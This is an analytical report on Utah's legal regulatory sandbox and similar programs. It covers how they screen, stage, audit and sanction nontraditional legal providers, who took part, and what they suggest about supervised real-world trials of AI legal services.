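# What Legal Regulatory Sandboxes Reveal About Supervised Real-World Trials of AI Services

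## What a legal regulatory sandbox is and why regulators tried one

A legal regulatory sandbox is a program in which a legal regulator waives specified rules for approved providers and monitors how they serve real clients. The rules normally exclude these providers: companies owned by nonlawyers, advisers without a law license, and software that delivers legal services itself. Providers must report to the regulator on what they do, and the regulator can withdraw their permission to operate. The Utah Supreme Court opened the first such program in the United States ("the Sandbox") in August 2020, and several Canadian provinces have run their own.

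The programs are small, but they matter beyond law because governments must also decide whether to forbid many other kinds of AI services, let companies release them, or first try them on real users under supervision.

### The rules that a sandbox waives

Every American state forbids the unauthorized practice of law (UPL), which means giving legal advice or representation without a license. Definitions vary, but people without a license can usually give general information about the law. They risk violating the rule when they apply the law to one person's facts or draft that person's documents. The rule exists to protect clients, who often cannot tell good legal advice from bad until a deadline has passed or a judge has ruled. Some mistakes are very hard to undo by then, for instance in an eviction or custody case.

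Rule 5.4, which nearly all states have in some form, bars lawyers from sharing fees or firm ownership with nonlawyers. Its defenders fear that outside owners would put profit ahead of clients and that service would suffer. *How Utah's judicial and state bar officials worked together for regulatory reform*, in the ABA Journal, gives this fear as the reason bars and courts resisted change for so long. Arizona, however, has abolished the rule, and the District of Columbia has allowed limited nonlawyer ownership since 1991, according to *Full Committee Meeting* (2026), from the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform. A legal services firm wholly or partly owned by nonlawyers is called an alternative business structure (ABS).

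Together, the two rules limit how a company can offer legal help. A company that writes software to answer tenants' questions about eviction risks a UPL case if the software advises a particular tenant. If the company instead brings in a lawyer as a partner and splits the fees, the lawyer breaks Rule 5.4. The company can still sell its software to law firms, but then the tenant has to find and pay a law firm.

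Critics say that rules of this kind keep affordable help off the market. The Utah Work Group on Regulatory Reform, in *Narrowing the Access-to-Justice Gap by Reimagining Regulation* (2019), complained that regulators imagine what could go wrong and then dictate a business model to prevent it, without measuring the risk. The court's reform committee, which has been planning since 2025 for what should follow the Sandbox, points out in *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) that consumer tax software applies law to a user's facts and produces a document. Some definitions of UPL would cover that, yet nobody proposes to shut it down. Prosecutions for UPL are rare, but the possibility of a prosecution or a lawsuit deters investors and legal aid groups, which have little money to spend on defending themselves.

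The committee also cites scholars who found that lawyers report UPL more often than consumers do, and who conclude that the motive is often to keep out competitors. The difference in reporting is weaker evidence of that motive than it seems, because a client who got bad advice from an unlicensed adviser may never learn that it was bad, and the lawyer who later takes over the case is best placed to notice.

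The Legal Services Corporation is the federally funded body that finances legal aid. Its most recent survey, from 2022, found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems (*LSC says $2 billion needed*, 2026). Its 2017 survey put the figure at 86%.

It is unclear how much of this gap the two rules cause. The Legal Services Corporation treats it mainly as a shortage of money. The organizations it funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them, and it has asked Congress for $2.14 billion, about four times its present budget, to serve them. Utah's reformers thought that charity and public funds would never be enough. Justice Deno Himonas, who led the reform on the court, argued that billions of dollars had already gone into volunteer efforts without closing the gap, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site. But price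 is only part of the problem. In the Corporation's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), 46% of those who had not sought help for at least one problem named cost as a reason. A cheaper provider might not bring in the rest.

### From financial regulation to law

Programmers use the word "sandbox" for an isolated environment in which they run untested code, so that a fault cannot spread. Financial regulators borrowed the name, but their sandboxes lack that isolation, because real customers take part and can suffer losses.

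The idea developed in Britain in 2015, when the Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority to study it. In *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the regulator described a "safe space" in which businesses could test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". It proposed giving new firms a restricted authorization that covered only their test. A firm that already had a license could get a waiver of particular rules, or a letter promising that the regulator would take no action over the test, though the letter would leave the firm fully liable to its customers. One option for protecting customers was to test only on people who had given informed consent, as in a clinical trial.

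One example in that document is close to the AI trials this report considers. A firm with an algorithm for financial advice would offer it to a limited number of consumers, and a human adviser would review each piece of advice before any transaction went through. The firm would learn how people used the system and how its advice compared with a professional's, while the adviser would catch errors.

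The Financial Conduct Authority opened the British sandbox to applications in June 2016. It accepted 50 of the 146 applicants in the first two rounds, and 41 of those accepted had tested a product or were doing so when it published its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). Every firm needed an exit plan so that the regulator could end a test at any point with little harm to customers. The report's main results were mostly about the firms. Three quarters of those in the first round had completed their tests, and about 90% of these were heading for a wider launch. The regulator thought it too early for firm conclusions about competition. These results are decent evidence that a sandbox helps companies reach the market, but they reveal little about whether customers did better than they would have otherwise.

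In law, the idea grew out of a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, an economist and law professor who had urged bar associations for years to relax their ethics rules, without success. In May 2018, she told a gathering of state supreme court justices and court administrators from the western states that courts should instead create a new regulator to license and oversee the nontraditional providers. Himonas and John Lund, then president of the Utah State Bar, were in the audience and took the proposal back to Utah.

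Hadfield set it out in April 2019 with Lucy Ricca, a former director of Stanford's center on the legal profession, in a policy outline for IAALS, the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System, a research institute at the University of Denver. Hadfield and Ricca (2019) wanted a regulator that would set a tolerable level of each kind of harm, license providers according to the risk they posed, collect data on what happened to clients, and penalize a provider only when harm passed the threshold. Two features of the outline shaped what came later:

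- Their list of five risks to consumers includes two that arise when people get no service at all: a person fails to use a right because they did not know they had it, or never enters the legal market. On this view a ban does harm as well.
- They rejected "perfect legal service by a lawyer" as the standard for judging a new provider. The regulator should compare it with the other options on the market and with having no help.

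The second point is reasonable but hard to apply, because a regulator needs to know how people fare with lawyers and how they fare alone, and courts do not routinely measure either.

The outline proposes a permanent regulator for the whole market and does not use the word "sandbox". The Utah Work Group on Regulatory Reform, whose members included Hadfield and Ricca, introduced the sandbox. Its August 2019 report borrowed the idea from finance and noted that no legal sandbox yet existed, although the regulator of solicitors in England had a scheme for waiving some of its rules. In the cycle the group described, the regulator first announces which rules it is willing to relax. Applicants then explain what they want to offer, what harm it might do and how they would measure that harm. The regulator gives those it accepts a letter of non-enforcement, which it can cancel at any time. They serve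 the public for perhaps six months to two years, tell customers that the service is part of an experiment, and share their data. At the end of the trial, the company may carry on, and the regulator may change the rule for everyone.

The work group saw an important difference between legal and financial sandboxes. Financial regulators used sandboxes partly to discover which rules stood in the way of new products. In law, the group thought it already knew which rules these were: the ban on the unauthorized practice of law (UPL), the ban on corporations practicing law, and the limits on sharing fees. It did not know what risks would follow once those rules were gone. A legal sandbox is therefore mainly a way to measure harm, and whether it is worth running depends on the quality of its data.

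A state bar committee reported in July 2020 that most members shared the goal but doubted the method, and that some feared the court cared more about the price of legal services than their quality. The court made changes, including clearer channels for complaints, and its five justices unanimously approved a pilot in August 2020.

### IAALS as designer and evaluator

Much of the evidence on Utah comes from IAALS, the institute that published the original model. Cornett and Bednarz (2025), who both work for IAALS, state in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* that Utah built its Sandbox largely on that model. The institute's four-part evaluation is the main study of the program, with a final version due after the pilot ends. In *Utah's Sandbox* (2025), IAALS calls itself an "independent evaluator". It is separate from the Utah court, but it has a stake in the sandbox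 idea. Bloomberg Law reported in *Utah to Test Initiative for Allowing Nonlawyer Legal Providers* (2019) that IAALS announced a project in October 2019 that it had devised partly to advance Utah's plans. Cornett and Bednarz thank Ricca and Lund, among others, for their part in the evaluation, and the six people they interviewed had all helped to develop or run the Sandbox.

None of this makes the figures wrong. Counts of services and complaints come from the Sandbox's monthly reports, so another researcher would get the same totals. The double role matters more where the evaluators had to choose which benefits to put a price on, what to compare them with, and how to interpret a low number of complaints. The reform committee's drafts offer a useful second opinion that is more skeptical in places. They are not fully independent either, since the Sandbox's director and an IAALS employee both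 sit on the committee's working groups.

### Three policies

Prohibition, open release and the supervised trial differ over who should bear the risk of finding out whether a new service is any good.

Those who favor prohibition assume that a bad service does more harm than no service, so people lose little by waiting. This is hard to check because a service that never reaches clients leaves no record of how they would have fared. The harm from waiting falls on people who go without help, and they do not appear in complaint files.

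Open release means offering a service to the public without prior permission or required monitoring. Users carry the risk, on the assumption that they will notice when something has gone wrong and that lawsuits will make the provider pay. The Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform doubts that lawsuits will do so, since people who handle their own legal problems may not be able to afford to sue.

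In a supervised trial, a service reaches real users in stages, with the permission of a regulator that monitors it and can stop it. The first users still run a risk, but the provider must report to the regulator, which must check for problems and shares the blame if it misses one. This works only if the regulator can see harm early enough to act and providers have a reason to apply. The second condition may be harder to meet. At a workshop in April 2019, about 30 potential entrants, investors and others told the Utah planners that they liked the idea. Some also pointed out that a failure inside a sandbox would be public, whereas a company could develop the same product outside without ever showing it to the regulator.

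Actual policy often mixes prohibition with open release. Under many states' definitions, a chatbot that gives a user specific legal advice is probably practicing law without a license, but hardly anyone has brought a case over it, so the policy in practice is close to open release. A few states have begun to exempt legal software from enforcement of unauthorized-practice rules on certain conditions.

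### The programs and the evidence

The main legal sandboxes are these:

- **Utah, August 2020.** The court first authorized two years. In spring 2021 it extended the term to seven, through the end of August 2027, as the Utah Courts announced in *Utah Supreme Court to Extend Regulatory Sandbox to Seven Years* (2021). The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation (the Innovation Office) runs it day to day.
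- **British Columbia, 2020.** The province's law society, which regulates its lawyers, runs the program.
- **Ontario, 2021.** Here too the regulator is the law society.
- **Indiana, Minnesota and Washington.** All three had sandboxes under development in August 2025, when Cornett and Bednarz counted Utah's as the only active one in the United States.

Together with the places that took another course, they have produced several kinds of evidence, which answer different questions:

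- The rules and procedures of a sandbox show what harm its regulator was in a position to detect and stop.
- Records of participants show who wanted to enter, and whether software providers came at all.
- Complaints show the harm that clients noticed and reported, activity reports show how much service lay behind those complaints, and audits, in which independent lawyers read a provider's redacted client files, can catch bad work that clients missed.
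- Surveys of providers and estimates of economic value bear on benefit, but only a controlled experiment has a comparison group, meaning similar people who got different help or none.
- The records of Canada, Arizona and England can show whether Utah's results hold under other rules.
- Cases in which regulators banned AI legal help, left it alone or exempted it on conditions show what happens without a trial.
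- Newer sandboxes for AI services, some of them outside law, show how a regulator can stage and monitor a system that advises people directly.

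## How Utah's Sandbox screens, stages and monitors providers

The Utah Supreme Court created the Sandbox through Standing Order 15, which took effect on August 14, 2020. The court changed the rules several times during the pilot, most importantly in letters of March 2023 and September 2024, which it later reprinted with the order for its reform committee (Utah Supreme Court, 2025). Cornett and Bednarz followed the changes up to February 2025, and the procedure described below is mainly the one in force then.

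A hypothetical example can show how these rules would treat AI. A company has built a chatbot for Utah tenants who have received an eviction notice. The chatbot asks a tenant about her lease and rent, tells her what defenses she has, and drafts the answer she must file in court, all without a lawyer checking its work.

In its first manual, part of the Utah Supreme Court's *Sandbox Authorization Packet Tanner LLC* (2020), the Innovation Office foresaw companies giving basic legal advice through a chatbot. According to a draft by the reform committee's working group on AI, which the Utah Supreme Court (2026) posted for a September meeting, only one company got permission to work with little or no lawyer involvement, and it withdrew without launching. So nobody has seen the strictest version of the procedure work from beginning to end, and the chatbot's path through it has to be inferred from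 the rules.

### Five principles and a missing number

In the order, the court gave the regulator five principles:

- Regulation should depend on the risk to consumers, in proportion to the harm that the evidence supports.
- The regulator should judge that risk against the legal help people can get now.
- It should set "probabilistic thresholds for acceptable levels of harm".
- It should rely on data from the legal market wherever possible.
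- It should use revenue and costs to encourage providers to behave well.

Whether a service is found to reduce or increase harm depends heavily on the comparison with existing help, which echoes Hadfield and Ricca's outline. Suppose 100 tenants use the chatbot and 10 lose cases they could have won. If 30 of the 100 would have lost such cases on their own, the chatbot has reduced harm, even though it gave 10 people bad advice. If they would otherwise have gone to a good legal aid office, and only two would have lost such cases, the chatbot has increased harm.

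The court defined a threshold as the probability of a harm combined with its size. The Innovation Office was to set a threshold for each harm, and enforcement would generally begin when the evidence of harm exceeded it. The regulator might do nothing about harm below that level. Harmed clients could still sue, but the court acknowledged that some would suffer harm without any enforcement action.

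The office does not seem to have put a number on any threshold. None appears in the order, the 2020 manual, the two letters or Cornett and Bednarz's account of the 2024 manual. In the 2020 manual, the office wrote that companies with majority nonlawyer ownership could report less "when [x happens]", but it never replaced the placeholder. When the Utah Supreme Court (2022) amended the order, it loosened the test for leaving the Sandbox. Providers had needed to keep harm below "threshold levels", and now had to avoid "material consumer harm", though the enforcement section still referred to a threshold.

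The regulator had a reasonable excuse for not setting a numerical limit on harms in 2020, because nobody knew how often lawyers' clients suffered the same harms and any number would have been close to a guess. But without a limit, the chatbot company cannot know in advance how many wrong answers would lead the regulator to withdraw its permission, and an outsider cannot check whether the regulator kept to its own standard.

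### Which harms count

The Innovation Office regulates three harms to clients:

- The client gets an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result. The chatbot might overlook a valid defense, for example, so that the tenant loses her home.
- The client fails to use a legal right through ignorance or bad advice. The chatbot might give the wrong deadline, so that the tenant loses by default.
- The client buys a legal service that is unnecessary or wrong for the problem, such as a document the tenant did not need.

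Hadfield and Ricca's 2019 model listed five harms. Cornett and Bednarz compared that list with Utah's and found that Utah had widened one harm, the failure to use a right. The 2019 version covered only people who did not know they had the right, while Utah's also covers people who received bad advice. Utah dropped three other parts of the model.

The biggest loss from the 2019 model was its comparative definition of harm, under which a client was harmed by doing worse than with the next best alternative. Utah asks only whether the result was inaccurate or inappropriate, which fits poorly with the court's own principle that risk is relative. For example, a tenant may get a tolerable settlement through a chatbot when a free legal aid lawyer would have won the case. That counts as harm under the 2019 definition but probably not under Utah's. Utah's definition is much easier to apply, though,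 because an experienced lawyer can recognize a legal error in a file without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

Overpayment is also no longer a regulated harm. The office still records what each client pays, and the court wrote in March 2023 that the monthly analysis looked for "disproportionate cost". But a tenant who paid far too much for correct and useful advice would not have suffered any of the three regulated harms.

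Finally, Utah left out the harm to people who never enter the legal market. The omission makes sense for enforcement, because it would be hard to blame any one provider for that harm. But it means the regulator doesn't track the main harm of prohibition.

The 2020 manual contained the beginnings of a comparison group. The office wanted providers in the moderate and high tiers to track outcomes, such as whether a client obtained a divorce, both in cases their new service had assisted and in cases it had not. Cornett and Bednarz do not include this item in their list of required data for 2025. If the comparison had been kept and had worked, Utah would have been much better able to tell whether clients benefited.

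### Innovation levels

How closely the regulator watches a provider depends on its innovation level.

| Level | Who does the legal work | Example | Reports | Audit | Closed services needed for a license |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Licensed lawyers, in a business that shares ownership or fees with nonlawyers | Tanner, an accounting firm that planned to hire a lawyer for its business clients | Every 3 months | None | 50 |
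| Moderate | Nonlawyers or software, with a Utah lawyer who oversees development and keeps checking quality | Rasa Legal, which used software to help people clear criminal records | Monthly | If the court wants one | 100 |
| High | Nonlawyers or software, with little or no continuing involvement of a lawyer | The invented tenant chatbot | Monthly | Always, after 20 to 30 closed files | 150 |

The Sandbox launched with four levels, and Tanner was in the "low-moderate" level, which has since merged with the lowest. The court also stopped calling them risk levels. Cornett and Bednarz explain that "risk" sounded negative, though both it and its replacement convey that the services are new and uncertain.

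The office ordered the levels on the assumption that risk rises with distance from "our historical norms." In its 2020 manual, it explained that little is known about how new models will work, and that it was assuming lawyers would catch poor advice. It had some evidence on nonlawyer ownership, from studies in Britain and Australia that found no harm to consumers, but nothing similar for software. The office hoped to replace this scheme with finer categories based on a service's complexity, so that filling in a document would count differently from representing someone in court. Those categories would have been a better guide to the dangers of software, but the 2025 levels still depend on the lawyer's role.

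The scheme also gives the chatbot company a strong reason to hire a lawyer. A Utah lawyer who supervises the chatbot's development and directs regular quality reviews would move the company to the moderate level. The definition requires a continuing role, so a lawyer who only helped to build the chatbot would not be enough. At the moderate level, the company would avoid the compulsory assessment before launch and the automatic audit, and could get a license after 100 closed services instead of 150. Tenants are safer if the lawyer's checks are thorough, but if the checks are superficial, the company mainly gets lighter supervision.

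### From application to launch

The chatbot company first submits an application and a $250 fee. In the application, it describes its owners, structure and service, lists the rules it wants the court to waive (here, the ban on unauthorized practice), and assesses the risk to clients. It must also be ready, or nearly ready, to start.

A high-innovation provider has to name one specific, limited service. In its letter of March 2023, the Utah Supreme Court gave responding to an eviction notice as an example, so the tenant chatbot fits well, but a general legal chatbot would not. Staying within one service is harder for a modern language model than for the form-filling software of 2020, because tenants will also ask about their debts or immigration status, and the model can produce an answer to almost any question. The company would have to prevent answers outside the authorized service, since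 providing them is itself a violation.

Until 2023 the office could not verify what applicants disclosed about disbarments and criminal records. Now everyone who controls the company or provides more than 10% of its financing must consent to a state criminal background check and a credit check. They also sign a form, under penalty of perjury, about past fraud, discipline and violations of court orders. They accept core duties that lawyers owe to clients, including loyalty and confidentiality, and take a one-hour ethics course. A disbarred lawyer may not own more than 10% of a provider. These requirements may keep out dishonest owners, but they don't test whether the chatbot gives correct advice.

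The office passes a complete application to the Legal Services Innovation Committee, a group of court-appointed volunteers. The committee discusses it at a monthly public meeting and votes on whether to recommend it. The justices make the final decision and can grant all or part of what the company requests. By June 2024, according to Cornett and Bednarz, they had not rejected any applicant the committee recommended, so in practice the office and the committee did the screening.

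Early screening could be quick. The office recommended Tanner, an accounting firm that wanted to employ a licensed lawyer, on December 7, 2020, and the Utah Supreme Court authorized it two days later. According to the court's file, the office identified two specific risks, nonlawyer ownership and communications with clients, and referred to the manual for the details. One line of the order contains a different company's name, presumably left over from another applicant's document. A light review was probably proportionate for this kind of applicant.

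The chatbot would go through a stricter review. It would first get only provisional authorization, which lasts up to 24 months and does not allow it to serve anyone. Two independent lawyers with experience in landlord and tenant law would then assess the service, for a fee of $1,000 per legal area. If they were satisfied, the company would get full authorization and could serve the public.

Lawyers are the right people to judge the content of an answer because they can recognize a missed defense. It is less clear whether they know how to test a language model, which may answer the same question differently on another day or answer incorrectly when a tenant words it unusually. The rules do not require a technical assessor to work with them.

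After launch, a company must also get the office's approval to add a legal area or a new service model. If the change would materially increase the risk, the court decides instead. These rules suited businesses whose services change when managers decide to change them. If the chatbot company replaced its underlying language model, every answer might change while the legal area and service model stayed the same, and it is unclear whether the company would need approval.

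### Reports, disclosures and audits

Once the chatbot is open, the company sends the office a monthly data file with a record of every service:

- the start and end dates
- the service the client wanted and the service the client got
- the legal area, the legal issue and the method of service
- the amount paid
- the legal outcome and the status of the service
- any complaint

Analysts can look for poor outcomes or for a mismatch between what clients wanted and what they got. This is fairly straightforward with a lawyer's case, because the lawyer knows when it ended and who won. But a tenant using an AI service may close the chat after ten minutes and never return. The company cannot know whether she kept her home unless she tells it or it follows the court case, so the outcome field, which is the most important one, could often be empty or a guess. In 2020 the office also wanted high-risk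 providers to report how many clients came back to have errors fixed, which would have suited software well, but Cornett and Bednarz do not list that field among the current ones.

The company must tell tenants that they are not dealing with a lawyer. The wording in the 2020 manual includes warnings that the landlord could be using the same service and that the company might have to hand over what the tenant typed. Attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's conversations with her lawyer out of court, may not protect a conversation with a chatbot. If the tenant tells the chatbot she has an unauthorized roommate, the landlord's lawyer might be able to use the admission. The office recognized that most people do not know enough about privilege to see this risk.

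Until September 2024, providers also displayed a badge identifying them as authorized by the Innovation Office. The court withdrew it because some companies seemed to be using it as an endorsement. Providers must now prominently invite complaints and feedback instead. Since the 2023 changes, every client should also receive a short survey with a rating from 0 to 10 and an open question, "How did you benefit from using this legal service?" The court wanted evidence of benefit, but this question is a poor way to get it because the wording presupposes that the client benefited. The survey email also includes a link for complaints.

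The service quality audit is the most thorough check. When the chatbot has closed 20 to 30 files, the company removes the clients' identifying details from 20 of them and pays $2,000, which goes entirely to the auditing. The office picks and trains two Utah lawyers who know the field, but doesn't tell them the company's name. They read the files separately under a standard protocol, and the office adds their findings to its assessment of the company's risk. In 2024, the Utah Supreme Court agreed with its innovation committee that audits of moderate- and high-innovation providers were "the most valuable source of information on consumer harm".

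An audit of this size can catch a service that is often wrong, but it cannot rule out rare errors. If auditors find no mistakes in 20 files drawn at random, the true share of files with mistakes could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Even 150 files without a mistake, the number the chatbot must close before it can get a license, would only lower that limit to 2%. The company also gathers the files itself, and Cornett and Bednarz do not mention a random draw. In 2020 the office planned to have more conversations reviewed every month but did not specify how many, writing only *n*.

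Utah grants permission in stages, but Cornett and Bednarz describe no limit on how many clients a provider may serve before its first audit is finished. A lawyer might take months to close 20 eviction files, whereas a popular chatbot could do it in a day. By the time the two lawyers had read those 20 files, the chatbot might have advised thousands of tenants. In the British financial regulator's example of an automated adviser, the number of customers was capped and a person checked each recommendation.

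The regulator has a stronger tool for monitoring software, but apparently has not used it. The order allows anonymous testing and "secret shopper" tests, in which someone poses as a client. Such tests are slow and expensive with a law firm, but the office could submit hundreds of invented eviction cases to the chatbot in an afternoon, repeat them after each update, and compare the answers with a lawyer's. Cornett and Bednarz describe the monitoring at length but do not mention any such test.

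### Enforcement

Every provider starts with green status. The 2024 manual, as Cornett and Bednarz summarize it, gives these examples of how it can lose it:

| Status | Examples of what leads to it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Green (satisfactory) | No known problem | None |
| Blue (watch) | Data up to 3 days late, no reply to the office for 15 days, suspected work outside the authorization | Service continues |
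| Yellow (warning) | Data up to 14 days late, no reply for 30 days, probable work outside the authorization | Service continues |
| Orange (suspended) | Data 15 or more days late, no reply for 60 days, confirmed work outside the authorization | All Sandbox services stop until the provider resolves the problem |
| Red (terminated) | Chronic, multiple or severe problems | All Sandbox services end, and the office publishes the termination |

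The office thus counts the days when data are late, but it describes harm to clients only as minor, moderate or severe, again with no threshold for how many people harmed is too many. It can therefore tell more easily whether a company has missed a deadline than whether the company has hurt too many people.

Suppose a tenant complains that the chatbot gave her the wrong deadline. The office puts the company on blue status and considers whether the complaint involves one of the three harms and whether harm is probable. If so, it asks the company to explain. If the explanation does not resolve the complaint, the company moves to yellow and gets a chance to fix the problem while the office investigates further. The office recommends action to the innovation committee only after it has confirmed the harm. The committee may then let the company resolve the problem, or it may stop the service.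 Under the Utah Supreme Court's *Utah Sup. Ct. R. Prof'l. Prac. 11-704*, the committee can suspend or terminate a provider, and the provider can ask the committee to reconsider and then appeal to the court.

This sequence is fair to the company and sensible for a human adviser, whose mistake in one case may never recur. But a chatbot can repeat a wrong deadline to every tenant who asks. Neither blue nor yellow status restricts the service, so the chatbot could keep giving the wrong deadline during the investigation, unless the company corrected it voluntarily or the committee stepped in early. The committee could suspend the service quickly, because the court has made it responsible for immediate action on complaints. The normal sequence, however, lets the service keep running while the facts are still uncertain, which is when a fast-growing AI service would do the most damage.

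### The annual license and the fees

After at least 12 months of satisfactory progress, the chatbot company could apply for an annual license. It would need 150 closed services, a successful compliance review and a satisfactory audit. With the license, the company would remain in the Sandbox under lighter supervision, reporting every six months instead of every month. This may be too early for software, since 150 conversations are a small sample and the results may no longer apply after an update.

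By then a for-profit company would have paid $3,250 for its application, the assessment and the audit, plus the cost of background checks. The annual fee is a flat $5,000. Before February 2025 it was $250 plus 0.5% of revenue from Sandbox services, so providers with less than $950,000 of that revenue now pay more. In 2023 the court had praised the old formula for tying fees to revenue. The change shifts more of the cost to small companies, which are the most likely to be trying something new.

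The fees were supposed to fund the program. But in March 2023, the Innovation Office cost about $384,000 a year to run, and the court expected only about $25,000 in fees in the next fiscal year. Grants and federal money had covered most of the early expenses.

### How it ran in practice

For most of its life, the Sandbox had about two full-time employees, and the innovation committee's volunteers, who met monthly, did much of the remaining work. According to the Utah Supreme Court's working group on AI, the office brought in no technology experts or advanced data consultants, and vetting involved no expertise in particular legal subjects beyond what the staff and volunteers happened to have. One of the five volunteers in 2023 was an expert on court technology, but that is different from being able to examine a language model. Utah's separate AI office has five people for three companies.

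The working group concluded that two people were not enough, that vetting and audits both took a lot of work, and that vetting was sometimes slow. Its draft doesn't give an average waiting time, only a note to add one.

In July 2023 the court moved the office's daily operations to the Utah State Bar, the lawyers' own organization, but kept the final decision on every authorization. Christiansen (2023), writing as the bar's president, welcomed the court's changes in *The Sandbox 2.0*. The move saved money, because the bar already had administrative staff, and it matched how Utah regulates lawyers. It also meant that the person who prepared providers' applications for review now worked for an organization whose members compete with those providers. The court had already agreed to add a bar commissioner and two practicing lawyers to the innovation committee, in response to complaints that its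 membership was too narrow.

By March 2023 the court had stopped accepting applications while it put new rules in place, which it planned to apply to new applicants from July 1. In September 2024 it still had to direct the office to resume processing applications. The audits had also been on hold, so for a time the regulator lacked what the court considered the best evidence of harm. These delays came as large language models were coming into wide use. A company that had finished the tenant chatbot in early 2023 could have waited well over a year for an answer, or released the product as general legal information without applying. The working group reports that investors and entrepreneurs found the shifting rules less and less attractive.

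The Utah Supreme Court also narrowed which providers it would accept. From July 2023, applicants had to show that authorization would help them reach people whom the legal market served badly. Money for advertising an ordinary legal service did not count. In September 2024, the court added that these people had to be in Utah and that the effect in the state had to be substantial relative to the provider's overall reach. It had found that three quarters of the participants were low-innovation companies with unusual ownership, that some took up a disproportionate amount of staff time, and that a sizable group had no meaningful presence in Utah. It ordered a review of all existing participants and stopped accepting for-profit companies that mainly offered immigration services, because it considered the risk of harm from them high and the chance of useful innovation low.

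The court's new test excludes companies that expect to serve only "an incidental number of Utah clients". A small company with a chatbot for Utah tenants would probably pass, but a national AI company with the same chatbot might not. The rule made sense for a two-person office supervising businesses with little connection to Utah. For AI, though, it tends to exclude the largest providers, whose mistakes would reach the most people.

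The innovation committee has had to meet in public since 2023, and the court ordered the office to publish approved applications. But Cornett and Bednarz found that the office had taken down its archive of monthly reports and limited access to the authorization files, which it now posts only for current participants.

The largest gap is at the end of the process. In 2020 the court planned for safe providers to leave the Sandbox with a license for the general market, and it allowed for licensing a whole category of service at once. The 2022 version of the order made this depend on whether the court decided to permit exits at all. By February 2025 the only ways out were still withdrawal and termination. The court came closest to offering another with low-innovation companies it wanted to remove, when it offered to protect their lawyers from discipline if the companies carried on under the same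 ownership.

The annual license expires with the pilot in August 2027. Under the original order, providers in good standing that posed little risk "will be able to continue" after the pilot. In 2022 the court changed this to "may, at the discretion of the Court". The chatbot company could therefore reach the end of the pilot having met every requirement and harmed nobody, and still not know whether it would be allowed to keep serving tenants.

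## Who entered the Sandbox and what they offered

The Utah Supreme Court wrote the Sandbox's rules broadly enough to cover an AI lawyer, but it admitted almost nothing like one. In most of the businesses it authorized, licensed lawyers did the legal work, and the new feature was that a nonlawyer owned part of the business or shared its fees.

### Applications, authorizations and exits

The Innovation Office published monthly activity reports from October 2020 to January 2024. Cornett and Bednarz copied the figures out by hand:

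| Month | Applications to date | Authorized providers | Low innovation | Moderate | High | Providers that had ever reported data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 31 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| July 2021 | 50 | 30 | 16 | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| July 2022 | 79 | 42 | 28 | 13 | 1 | 26 |
| February 2023 | 105 | 49 | 37 | 11 | 1 | 31 |
| January 2024 | 105 | 51 | 37 | 14 | 0 | 33 |

After the first year, nearly all the growth was in low-innovation providers. Their number more than doubled between July 2021 and January 2024, while the number of moderate-innovation providers rose from 13 to 14. Applications stopped at 105 because the court had paused them.

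Many authorized companies never launched a service. At least 18 of the 51 authorized companies in January 2024 had not reported even one month of data, and every company that did launch seems to have reported on its service.

The only high-innovation company was among them. It was in the monthly counts by July 2021 and still there in February 2023, so it held its authorization for at least 19 months without serving anyone, and then withdrew. The court's reform committee has given conflicting accounts of this company. In an interim report that the Utah Supreme Court (2026) received in February, the committee wrote that the court had approved no lawyer-free models. Its working group on AI wrote in August that there had been one, which the monthly counts support.

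The program then shrank quickly, from 39 participants in 2022 to 11 on April 30, 2025, according to Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025). Most of those that left did so because the court had tightened its admission test. The ABA Journal's *Nearly 30 legal entities may leave Utah’s regulatory sandbox program* cited a court administrator who had told Reuters that at least 27 participants had left or might be leaving because of the new rules. One was Rocket Lawyer, an online legal services company and one of the first entrants, which moved its efforts to Arizona.

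The April 2025 count of 11 seems to be the most recent. The committee's February 2026 interim report listed seven providers as current participants, and at least one of them had left by late August.

### What the companies wanted from the waiver

Stanford's first study of the two states, *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2022), sorted the providers by type. *The high highs and low lows of legal regulatory reform*, by Ricca and Ambrose, reports that about 35% were traditional law firms and 18% were companies from outside law that had added legal services to their business.

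Some of the changes were small. The owner of Bee Bankruptcy Law joined so that he could give his paralegal a 10% share of the firm, according to *Data from Utah's Sandbox Shows Extraordinary Promise, Refutes Fears of Harm* (DeMeola, 2021). DeMeola worked for IAALS, the institute that evaluates the program. The reform committee later described a firm sharing ownership with a paralegal as one of the better uses of the ownership waiver, though it considered the effect on access to legal help unproven.

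Other participants relied on people without law licenses. Holy Cross Ministries, a nonprofit in Salt Lake City, planned to train two of its community health workers to give bilingual advice on medical debt. The need was far larger than two people could meet. DeMeola cites an estimate of nearly 22,000 medical-debt lawsuits in Utah each year, about a third of the state's debt-collection cases.

Several technology companies used the Sandbox to add lawyers to their services rather than do without them. Rule 5.4 had kept these companies from employing lawyers to serve their customers. When Rocket Lawyer joined in 2020, it planned to give its Utah customers access to new staff attorneys as well as its existing network of independent ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rocket Lawyer to Join Utah’s Legal Services Provider ‘Sandbox’*. Hello Divorce, an online service, starts customers with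 automated legal information and offers human help at higher prices. In most states, it has to refer anyone who wants a lawyer to a separate law firm, and it cannot charge one flat fee for the software and the lawyer together. In Utah, it could offer both in one business.

### Three providers with software

In its draft of August 26, 2026, the Utah Supreme Court's working group on AI names 1Law, Superlegal/Lawgeex and Rasa Legal as moderate-innovation providers whose services had software components. A Utah lawyer must keep checking quality at this level, but the group does not report how often a lawyer checked an answer before the client saw it. That figure would show much more clearly how independent the software was.

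**1Law** was one of the first companies in the Sandbox, and nonlawyers owned more than half of it. In 2021 it helped people complete court documents at little or no cost and gave related legal advice through chatbots, instant messages and nonlawyer staff. Of the services known to have opened, it was probably the closest to an AI adviser, but people worked alongside the software, and its chatbots dated from 2021, well before today's language models. The working group now describes 1Law's field as personal injury "and other legal areas", which suggests that the company's business has changed. It was still a participant in February 2026.

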